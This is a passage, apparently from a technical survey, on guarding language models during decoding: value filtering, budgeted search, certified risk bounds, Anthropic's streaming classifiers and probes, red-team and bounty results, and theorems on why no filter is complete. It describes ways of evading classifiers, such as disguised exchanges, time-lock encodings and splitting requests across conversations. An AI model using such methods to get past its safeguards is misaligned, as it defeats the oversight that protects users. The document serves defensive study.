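Value-filtered decoding, the method that Einbinder and colleagues propose, removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the rest:

q(token) = p(token) / Z if V ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

Tokens that pass keep their relative probabilities. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution that excludes the low-value tokens. In the example, setting c = 0.5 removes "Sure", which gives the 94% chance of a safe reply calculated earlier. "Well" is still one and a half times as likely as "Sorry".

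Computing a value for every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so the software works with a sample:

1. Draw one token from the base model and estimate the value of the prefix that includes it.
2. If the value is at least c, accept the token and move on.
3. Otherwise, draw 39 more candidates and accept the first one that passes.
4. If all 40 fail, use the candidate with the highest value as a fallback.

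Each accepted token follows exactly the filtered distribution. Most tokens pass on the first draw, so the extra work falls mainly on risky passages.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that, for any prompt, filtering with exact values never makes a safe reply less likely, as long as at least one token passes at every step. The proof starts at the last token and works backwards, using the fact that removing the lowest numbers from a set cannot lower its average.

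With exact values, a filter that checked every token would do far better than this theorem guarantees. The value of a finished reply is either 0 or 1, so the filter would reject any last token that completed an unsafe reply. It would also always have a token it could accept, provided it started from a value of at least c. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, so at least one next token is as safe as the prefix. The 94% in the example is lower than 100% only because the filter acts on the first word alone. In real systems, the remaining unsafe replies come from errors in the estimated values and from the limited number of candidates.

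### Limiting unnecessary interventions

In the example, 20% of all replies start with "Sure" and end safely, out of 67% that are safe. By blocking "Sure", the filter disrupts 0.20 / 0.67 ≈ 30% of the safe replies. Checks on later tokens could disrupt more. Einbinder and colleagues derive an upper limit for the whole reply. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the share of safe replies that the filter ever disrupts is at most

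c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

For the example this is 1 × 0.33/0.67 ≈ 49%.

The proof tracks the evidence that a reply will turn out unsafe:

S = (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p).

S starts at 1 and moves in the opposite direction to the value. Among replies that end safely, the expected next S always equals the current S.

| First token | Share of safe replies | S after the token |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 30% | 0 |
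| "Well" | 40% | 0.23 |
| "Sure" | 30% | 3.05 |

The weighted average is 1, as it must be. Ville's inequality states that in a fair game that starts with 1 unit and allows no debt, the chance of ever reaching k units is at most 1/k. A value below 0.5 corresponds to S above 0.67/0.33 ≈ 2.03, so the chance of the value ever falling below 0.5 is at most 1/2.03, or about 49%.

Across many prompts, the formula averages (1 − p)/p over the safe replies. The limit is low when the base model is already safe, about 1% at p = 0.99 and c = 0.5. At p = 0.3 it exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee on the prompts where the model does worst.

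### Conformal calibration

The formula requires exact values, but the predictor only estimates them. In the tests, it ranked replies well, placing a random safe reply above a random unsafe one 94% to 96% of the time. But its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so a threshold of 0.5 does not correspond to a 50% chance of a safe ending.

Einbinder and colleagues therefore choose the threshold with conformal calibration, a statistical method that works for any predictor, however bad. The deployer collects replies that the base model wrote and the judge labelled as safe, and records the lowest estimated value along each. A threshold c would have disrupted exactly those replies whose lowest value is below c. If n is the number of replies and α the tolerated rate of unnecessary interventions, the deployer picks the highest threshold that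 disrupts no more than

⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1

of them, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. One calibration set had about 860 safe replies. For α = 0.05, the threshold may disrupt at most 42 of them.

The chance of disrupting a new safe reply is then at most α, if the new reply comes from the same mix of prompts and the same model as the calibration replies. The limit does not cover unsafe replies that the filter misses. A poor predictor still meets the limit, but only with a low threshold that blocks little.

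### What value filtering achieved

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on prompts from three public datasets. The results below are for one of them, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where 84% of the unguarded model's replies were safe.

| Tolerated rate α | Safe replies | Replies left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83% | 69 |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 64% | 65 |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 44% | 62 |
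| 0.65 | 96% | 31% | 57 |
| 0.85 | 96% | 13% | 45 |

At the strictest limit, the filter changed about 17% of replies without making the model measurably safer. It changed at most 5% of safe replies, so most of the replies it changed must have been unsafe. The filter detected these but replaced their tokens with only slightly better ones. A clear improvement in safety required a higher threshold, which also changed many safe replies.

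The largest improvement was on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the filter raised the share of safe replies from 0.76 to 0.935, compared with 0.795 for controlled decoding. The settings in this comparison favored the filter, which ran at α = 0.85, while controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, its weakest tested setting. Einbinder and colleagues advise against α = 0.85 because it leaves only 12% of replies unchanged. Across a range of settings, the filter's more reliable advantage was that its replies stayed much closer to the base model's. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter had no advantage in the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

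The filter was also less sensitive to errors in the values, beating controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons when the researchers added random noise to the estimates. The three-word example suggests why. If each estimate is wrong by up to 0.09, then with c = 0.5 no token crosses the threshold, and the filter's distribution does not change. Controlled decoding with λ = 10 would raise "Well" from 35% to 77% if its estimate were 0.09 too high and the others 0.09 too low. The filter loses this advantage when many tokens have values near the threshold.

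Changing one word could change whether a reply was safe. When a user asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, the base model's reply warned against tampering with them "without permission" and then gave instructions. The filter replaced "permission" with "authorization", and the new reply advised against trying. The filter also made a reply less safe. The base model refused to answer a question about petrol bombs, but after the filter changed a word in the middle of the refusal, the new reply began to describe the device.

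### Counting down a safety budget

A value function predicts the end of a reply but keeps no record of the harm already done. InferenceGuard, from Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, keeps such a record. A cost model scores the harm that each new token adds, and the shield subtracts that cost from a budget. If z is the remaining budget and C the cost of the next token, then

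z_new = (z − C)/γ, starting from z = d,

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. In the experiments d was 10 and γ was 0.999. The state of the system is now the prefix together with the remaining budget, so the same sentence can be acceptable early in a reply and too costly later.

Many earlier methods limited only the average cost. If half of all replies cost 0 and half cost 20, the average meets a limit of 10 although every second reply exceeds it. Ji and colleagues want every reply to stay within the budget. They define a task cost, which is low for helpful replies, and set it to infinity once the budget runs out. The shield then looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost. (A policy is a rule for choosing tokens.)

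The theorem holds because any policy with a nonzero chance of exhausting the budget would have an infinite expected cost. An optimal policy with a finite expected cost therefore stays within the budget almost surely, meaning with probability 1.

This result assumes that no token has a negative cost, because otherwise harmless text could refill the budget after a harmful passage. It also assumes that some policy can stay within the budget, that the shield finds the optimal policy, and that the internal activity the shield reads contains everything that determines future costs. "Safe" means only that the total cost assigned by the cost model stays within d.

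InferenceGuard itself searches through samples:

1. Draw 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. Score them. A continuation that has used up the budget gets a large penalty in place of an infinite one. An extra network of 0.7 billion parameters, the critic, can also predict whether the budget will last and how helpful the reply will be.
3. If none is acceptable, draw again and avoid the tokens that failed.
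4. Keep the best quarter and extend them until the reply is complete.

Ji and colleagues tested this on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B, which did.

| | Alpaca-7B within budget | Seconds per reply | Beaver-7B within budget | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 29.47% | 1.1 | 75.89% | 1.2 |
| InferenceGuard without critic | 88.14% | 65 | 99.7% | 39 |
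| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 71 | 100% | 39 |

These are large improvements, and the replies also scored higher for helpfulness than the unshielded ones. But about 9% of Alpaca's replies exceeded the budget, although the theorem guarantees that none will. The theorem applies to the best possible policy, whereas the search can choose only from the continuations it draws. If 10% of continuations were safe, 128 independent draws would almost certainly include a safe one, but if only 1% were safe, all 128 would fail 28% of the time. After the last permitted round, the software continues with the candidates it has, even if all of them are over budget. Beaver's safety training makes safe continuations more common, which probably explains most of its better result.

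A 100% success rate in a test does not establish that the probability of success is 1. Even if all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset produced replies within the budget, the true failure rate could still be close to 1 in 1,000.

The measurements also depart from the theorem's assumptions. The average costs reported for InferenceGuard are negative for both models, so the cost model evidently assigns negative costs to some text. The same cost model both guides the search and scores the result, so the 91.04% measures how often the search found replies that the model scored as safe, and is not an independent estimate of how many replies were harmless.

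### Certifying an average risk score

In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) instead accept that the shield will sometimes fail. They combine a decoding method with a statistical certificate that gives an upper bound on the shield's average risk score.

The decoding method checks the reply one claim at a time, where a claim is roughly a sentence. When the model is about to write a full stop or a line break, a guard model scores the text so far. This takes far fewer calls to the guard model than checking each token. If the risk is too high, the shield deletes the latest claim and the model rewrites it. If the reply stops making progress, the shield slightly disturbs the model's stored internal activity to get more varied attempts.

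Kang and colleagues state a theorem that, without these disturbances, the output follows the base model's distribution restricted to replies that the guard accepts. The theorem assumes that one unacceptable claim makes the whole reply unacceptable. But rewriting only the latest claim does not generally produce that distribution. If the opening word in the three-word example counts as the first claim, the guard accepts "Sure" and then rejects harmful second claims until a harmless one appears, so half of all replies still open with "Sure". In the restricted distribution, the share is 0.20/0.67, or 30%. Both the shield and the restricted distribution exclude claims that the guard rejects, but the shield keeps more replies with a risky opening because the guard has no value function to estimate what usually follows.

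The certificate comes from testing and does not depend on this theorem. The deployer runs the complete shielded system on a set of calibration prompts and records the guard's risk score, from 0 to 1, for each reply. Standard inequalities give an upper limit on the true average score at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, a measured average of 0.05 gives a limit of about 0.12 with 100 prompts and about 0.07 with 1,000. The deployer can also test several settings of the shield and certify those that meet a target. In the experiments, every certified setting stayed below its target of 0.10, including on prompts with suffixes optimised to jailbreak the model.

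The proof limits the average score across replies, although the paper words the limit as if it applied to each reply. With an average of 0.05, 95% of replies could score 0 and the other 5% could score 1. The limit also applies to the guard's scores, so harm that the guard misses counts as zero.

### What each guarantee depends on

| Guarantee | What it is relative to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
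| Value filtering never makes a safe reply less likely | An exact value function | How much estimation errors matter |
| Formula for unnecessary interventions | An exact value function | The same |
| Calibrated limit on unnecessary interventions | The judge's labels and the calibration distribution | How many unsafe replies get through |
| InferenceGuard stays within its budget | A cost model without negative costs, and an optimal policy | Whether the search draws enough samples |
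| C-SafeGen's limit on average risk | The guard model's scores and the calibration distribution | Single replies, and harm the guard misses |

The two statistical guarantees assume that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts, but an attacker can write prompts that do not. A deployer who expects attacks needs a separate calibration set of attacks and has to update it as the attacks change.

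### Running costs

The amount of computation a learned shield needs depends mainly on how many candidates it generates and how often it calls the judge. Value filtering needs little because its predictor is small and reuses the base model's internal activity. InferenceGuard took 39 to 71 seconds on V100 chips for replies of at most 128 tokens, which is too slow for a live conversation, although newer hardware would help. Kang and colleagues' method took about 7 seconds per reply, or under 5 when it stored the guard's earlier computations, while choosing the safest of 10 complete replies took more than 40 seconds. The small model in Wang and colleagues' shield also drafts tokens for the large model to check in parallel. This cut the time per token on Llama2-13b by 29%, making the shielded model faster than the unshielded one.

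Checking candidates at every step can be a worse use of compute than checking only complete replies. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a 1-billion-parameter judge to guard an 8-billion-parameter model against attacks that force the reply to open harmfully. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations per reply, choosing the safest of several complete replies let about 50% of attacks succeed, while beam search, which checks candidates at every step, let about 70% succeed. Beam search used much of its compute on the judge, which the other method called only once per complete reply.

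Qiu and colleagues retrained the judge to score all possible next tokens in a single call. With this change, their shield needed about 60 trillion operations to reduce the attack success rate to roughly 40%, compared with 190 trillion for choosing among complete replies. Even with their widest search, 34% of attacks still succeeded, and the replies were at most 32 tokens long. Such a judge also works only with models that share its vocabulary.

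### Signs that the judge is wrong

Some errors can be found without new labels. The value of a prefix must equal the average value of the next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If a predictor gives the empty reply 0.8 but gives the three possible opening words 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, with a weighted average of 0.67, its values are inconsistent. A deployer can check this automatically on thousands of prefixes. Passing the check does not prove that the values are right, since a predictor that always outputs 0.8 would pass.

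Other checks need labelled replies. Among prefixes with an estimated value of 0.8, about 80% should lead to safe replies. The deployer should also count how many unsafe replies the predictor catches. Most replies in Einbinder and colleagues' tests were safe, so the predictor could be right about 92% to 95% of the time even though, at a threshold of 0.5, it caught only 53% to 78% of the unsafe ones, depending on the dataset and the part of the reply. If unnecessary interventions on new safe replies rise clearly above the calibrated limit, the traffic or the model has probably changed.

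A cost model can also give useless text a high safety score. Ji and colleagues tested a version of ARGS that used the cost model to choose tokens. On Beaver, it kept 98.4% of replies within the budget, but their average helpfulness score was close to zero and the published examples are broken sentences. The cost model accepted them because incoherent text is rarely harmful.

Judges are also unreliable on text unlike their training data. Qiu and colleagues prove that if a token never appeared in their judge's training data, part of the judge's score for that token keeps its arbitrary starting value. Their shield bans such tokens, which include many from languages other than English. A deployer with multilingual users cannot ban them and needs training data in each language.

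Errors shared by the shield and its test are the hardest to notice. Llama-3.1-8B labelled the training data for Einbinder and colleagues' predictor and also scored the results. The researchers compared its labels with their own on 280 replies, half labelled safe and half unsafe, and agreed on 91.4%. If the judge wrongly accepts a certain type of harmful reply, the predictor learns to let it through and the test counts it as safe. People, or a judge from another developer, therefore have to check the random sample of accepted replies.

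## Guarding a hosted model with classifiers that read as it writes

Value filtering and competing methods change which tokens a model produces. Anthropic instead protects its hosted models with a streaming check that does not affect how the decoder chooses tokens. A classifier scores the exchange as the tokens arrive, and when the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply or passes the request to another model. In Schneider's terms, this is a halting monitor, though one whose classifier can make mistakes.

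The score measures harm in the exchange so far, whereas a value function predicts how the reply will end. A perfect classifier would therefore not change the 40% of "Sure" replies that end safely.

### From a written policy to a threshold

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company trains these classifiers:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden classes of content. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.
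2. With Claude's help, they generate many prompts and replies in every class.
3. They translate these examples into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. They train classifiers on the results, together with a set of harmless queries from a contractor, which reduces false alarms.

When a new kind of attack appears, engineers can amend the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

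The classifier outputs a score, and the provider has to choose the threshold at which it refuses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, chose the threshold at which the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This fixes the refusal rate on similar traffic but doesn't limit how much harmful content the classifier misses, which developers have to measure separately with attacks.

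### The first generation

The 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic tested it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often a typical attacker would succeed.

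On ordinary traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which is small enough to be due to chance. The classifiers also raised the cost of computation by 23.7%, which is a lot for a provider to pay on every conversation.

People then tried to break the system, a practice called red-teaming, looking above all for a universal jailbreak, which is a single strategy that works on most or all questions in a field. An earlier prototype withstood 183 participants for more than 3,000 hours, but it refused too many harmless queries to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

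Two conditions made the demonstration easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have responded to the first successful attacks. Even so, the 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total, which is not much effort for a group with a strong motive.

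### Reading the whole exchange

Attackers evaded the first generation mainly by disguising requests and answers so that neither looked harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then reads the reply in batches of tokens together with the preceding conversation. In that context, a sentence that looks innocent alone may be recognisable as an answer to a dangerous question. The researchers found that a classifier trained on prompts could already do this, so they needed no special training method.

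To compare the designs, researchers paid red-teamers to seek detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that obtained harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

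Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against a system with the older design, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The rate per attempt fell by about half, but the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because it used a larger model to read the replies.

Running a capable classifier on every exchange wastes compute when almost all exchanges are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this waste with a two-stage cascade. A lightweight classifier reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. Since the second stage makes that decision, the first can raise many false alarms without any user noticing.

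In their version, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second, and about 10% of traffic reached the second. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. With newer models and other engineering improvements, the whole cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier and was about as hard to break.

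### Probes on internal activity

The first stage was now the main expense. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. The model computes these numbers anyway in order to choose its next token, so the probe only has to multiply each by a learned weight and add up the results. If a is the list of numbers from all of the model's layers, w the list of weights and b a constant, the score and the estimated probability of harm are

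z = w · a + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, this takes 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Each training label for such a probe describes a complete exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph. That is the correct output for a value function, but here it would cause false alarms.

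Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(z). A token with a score of 3 then counts e⁷ ≈ 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part high. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a very large weight, which suits a streaming check because one alarm ends the reply.

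They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word does not count as evidence of harm. In use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens has the same effect, and the system needs to store only one number.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The version that used all layers missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a smaller one, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. They counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the reply, so some of those attacks may have produced harmful text first.

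Combining the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's score stopped more attacks than either did alone. The two made different mistakes more often than a pair of separate classifiers did, probably because the probe uses information absent from the text. The researchers tuned the combination on the same exchanges they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result, but a plain average of the two scores did nearly as well.

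In the final design, the probe reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then decides on the combined score

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

Suppose the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3. The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of 0, that score is low enough for the reply to continue, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

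Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month as a shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring conversations without affecting them. The probe escalated 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges that reached it. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the system averages about 0.055 units of compute per exchange, roughly an eighth of the cascade's 0.43. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

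### How much harder the new system is to break

The following table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the older design.

| System | Cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
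| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The newer design greatly reduces the compute needed. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. The comparison is imperfect because the systems guarded different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and rewards over time.

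Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%. But the retrained system of the older design already had a rate of 0.073%, so the new architecture can explain only a small part of that drop. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

Universal jailbreaks became harder to find. Against the older design, red-teamers found four that answered all eight questions, after 27 hours of work on average. They found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against either of the later systems. However, Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. So even if red-teamers in a bounty find no universal jailbreak, attackers with more skill or better software still might.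 Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours.

OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first classifier checks only whether an exchange concerns a high-risk topic such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the exchanges that do. A topic filter is simple to define and rarely triggers on unrelated subjects, but it also escalates harmless biology questions, such as students' homework. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a jailbreak.

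### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model and are the clearest deployed case of safety that depends on a shield. Fable is open to everyone and has strict classifiers. Anthropic gave Mythos, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

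Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its output). SC Media reports that they first screen the model's internal activity and then run a classifier, a two-stage design like that of Cunningham and colleagues. At launch, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request they flagged, and the user received a notice. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

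That limit is a hundred times the earlier system's 0.05% flag rate. The two figures are not directly comparable because one session can contain many queries, but most of the gap probably comes from Fable's broader rule. The earlier classifiers were meant to catch help with weapons of mass destruction, while Fable's covered most biology and chemistry requests and much of cybersecurity.

The cybersecurity classifiers distinguish four kinds of use, which Anthropic lists with examples.

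| Kind of use | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services on a public network | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw in code | Allow |

The blocked part of the third row is a deliberate "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look clearly safe to pass, so the classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless. The margin makes the classifiers less likely to miss harmful requests. It also limits the harm from small evasions, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that the provider blocked out of caution.

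Before launch, an external bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another outside tester sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, plainly and with 30 published jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect an attack before anyone repeats it widely.

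In a reported bypass of the classifiers, Amazon researchers prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government applied export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. It then found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This suggests that the bypass reached only the classifiers' safety margin, not the abilities that set Fable apart.

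Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic repaired the shield in under three weeks without changing the model's abilities, but the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Disputes of this kind are hard to settle without an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with other available tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of its other features.

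Classifiers can also keep working when a model's own refusals fail. After a researcher publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable's safeguards, Anthropic replied that the classifiers are separate from the model, so defeating the model's refusals does not disable them, according to SecurityWeek. The company also said that those of the researcher's examples that really came from Fable contained only general, public information.

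### Narrower rules and vetted users

At launch, Fable passed almost every biology question to Opus, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Over the following weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out which harmless uses to allow, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic found that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the company gives no miss rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the narrower rule lets dangerous requests through more often.

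Fable still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by August was Opus 5, so it is of little use for drug development. A better classifier may not solve this, because research on a treatment can involve the same pathogen and methods as research on a weapon.

The cybersecurity rules changed in September with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change rather than greater accuracy, since Fable may now search for vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits or test defences by breaking in still go to an Opus model.

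The two versions share their weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of the safeguards on performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Opus models completed most of the tasks that Fable's safeguards interrupted, so the gap would probably have been wider without this fallback.

Version 5.2, released on November 9, again uses one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific computing tasks. This gap is smaller than the one for 5.1, but the tests are different, so it does not show that the safeguards have become less intrusive.

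Organisations that need the blocked abilities can apply for Mythos through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. A security consultant and an attacker may type the same request, and no classifier can tell from the text who they are or whether the system's owner has given permission. The programmes supply that information. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

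### Why no classifier can be perfect

Bounty programmes show how long particular people took to break particular systems. Two lines of theory ask whether any filter could be complete.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, use a classical result about programs to argue that a filter cannot in general decide what a text means or does. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a user's files. For any program Q, we could write a second program that simulates Q safely and deletes the files if Q finishes. We could then tell from the checker's verdict on the second program whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. A model can write programs, so a filter that must judge every program by its effects faces the same obstacle.

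They also argue that if a model can encode its answer so that only the user can decode it, almost any string could stand for a forbidden one, and a filter that reads only the output can't distinguish disguised answers from harmless ones.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to reach a related conclusion. Its argument applies to a filter that has less computing power than the model it guards, which is usually the case because a second model of the same size would be expensive. The argument uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to lock but take a set number of consecutive steps to open, however many processors work on them. If a puzzle takes more steps than the filter can run but fewer than the model can, only the model can read the message.

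From this they prove that for some models no efficient prompt filter works, because an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering the output is intractable.

### What the proofs assume

Neither the undecidability argument nor Amer and colleagues' theorem strictly applies once replies have a maximum length. That helps little in practice, because there is no general method for constructing the perfect filter.

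A stronger reply is that the argument rules out only filters that never err in either direction. A filter that refuses every program it cannot clear will block some harmless programs, but it can avoid letting harmful ones through. Fable's safety margin applies this idea with a fallible classifier. The same policy handles obvious encodings, since a provider can refuse text that its classifier cannot read. It fails when the disguised text looks like ordinary prose, the case that Ball and colleagues' proof covers.

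The proof relies on the standard but unproven assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. It also shows only that some models are vulnerable, not that every deployed model is. For the attack to work, the model has to notice the puzzle, carry out a long calculation without mistakes and then act on the result. A language model performs only a fixed number of consecutive steps per token, so for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results or run a program. The provider can monitor both, which makes the attack harder to hide, but it would still need a classifier that can understand the intermediate work.

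Disguise also makes the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. The model answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that had evaded the older classifiers. Guessing would give 25%, so the first attack left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half.

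An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon needs them to be correct, so a loss of this size provides real protection. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability, as Cunningham and colleagues warn. More capable models may also lose less ability when working with disguised text, so this protection could weaken as models improve.

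Probes are the most direct response to the cryptographic argument. A filter outside the model has to solve the puzzle itself, whereas a probe reads the internal activations the model produces while working on the answer. If the model has decoded a harmful request, those activations must contain that information in some form, and the provider has already run the computation that produces them. Ball and colleagues' conclusion does not rule out this approach, because it concerns filters without access to the model's internals.

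However, no one has proved that probes will work. A linear probe can detect only what a weighted sum of the model's internal activations reveals, and it learns the weights from examples of known attacks, so it may miss a request that the model represents in an unfamiliar way. Anthropic considers these activations much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's output, but red-teamers still found a high-risk vulnerability in the system that included a probe. Only whoever runs the model can use a probe, so the theorem still applies to a customer who filters a hosted model's replies.

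Glukhov and colleagues also point to users who collect harmless pieces in separate conversations. A provider can detect this only by linking the conversations. Partly for this reason, Anthropic began in June 2026 to require 30 days' storage of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including traffic from business customers. Some of those customers objected, and in September the company announced a version that keeps the records on the customer's own cloud systems. Automated checks of the records run there, and by default the customer's staff do any human review.

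## Keeping a shielded model useful

A text shield can easily obey rules that only forbid things. It nearly always has a safe option, because the decoder can pick the end-of-text token after any word, whereas a drone in a strong wind may have no safe move. A shield that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would obey all such rules. It is harder to ensure that the model answers legitimate requests. This is a liveness property, which no shield can enforce by blocking outputs.

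### Why blocking does not produce answers

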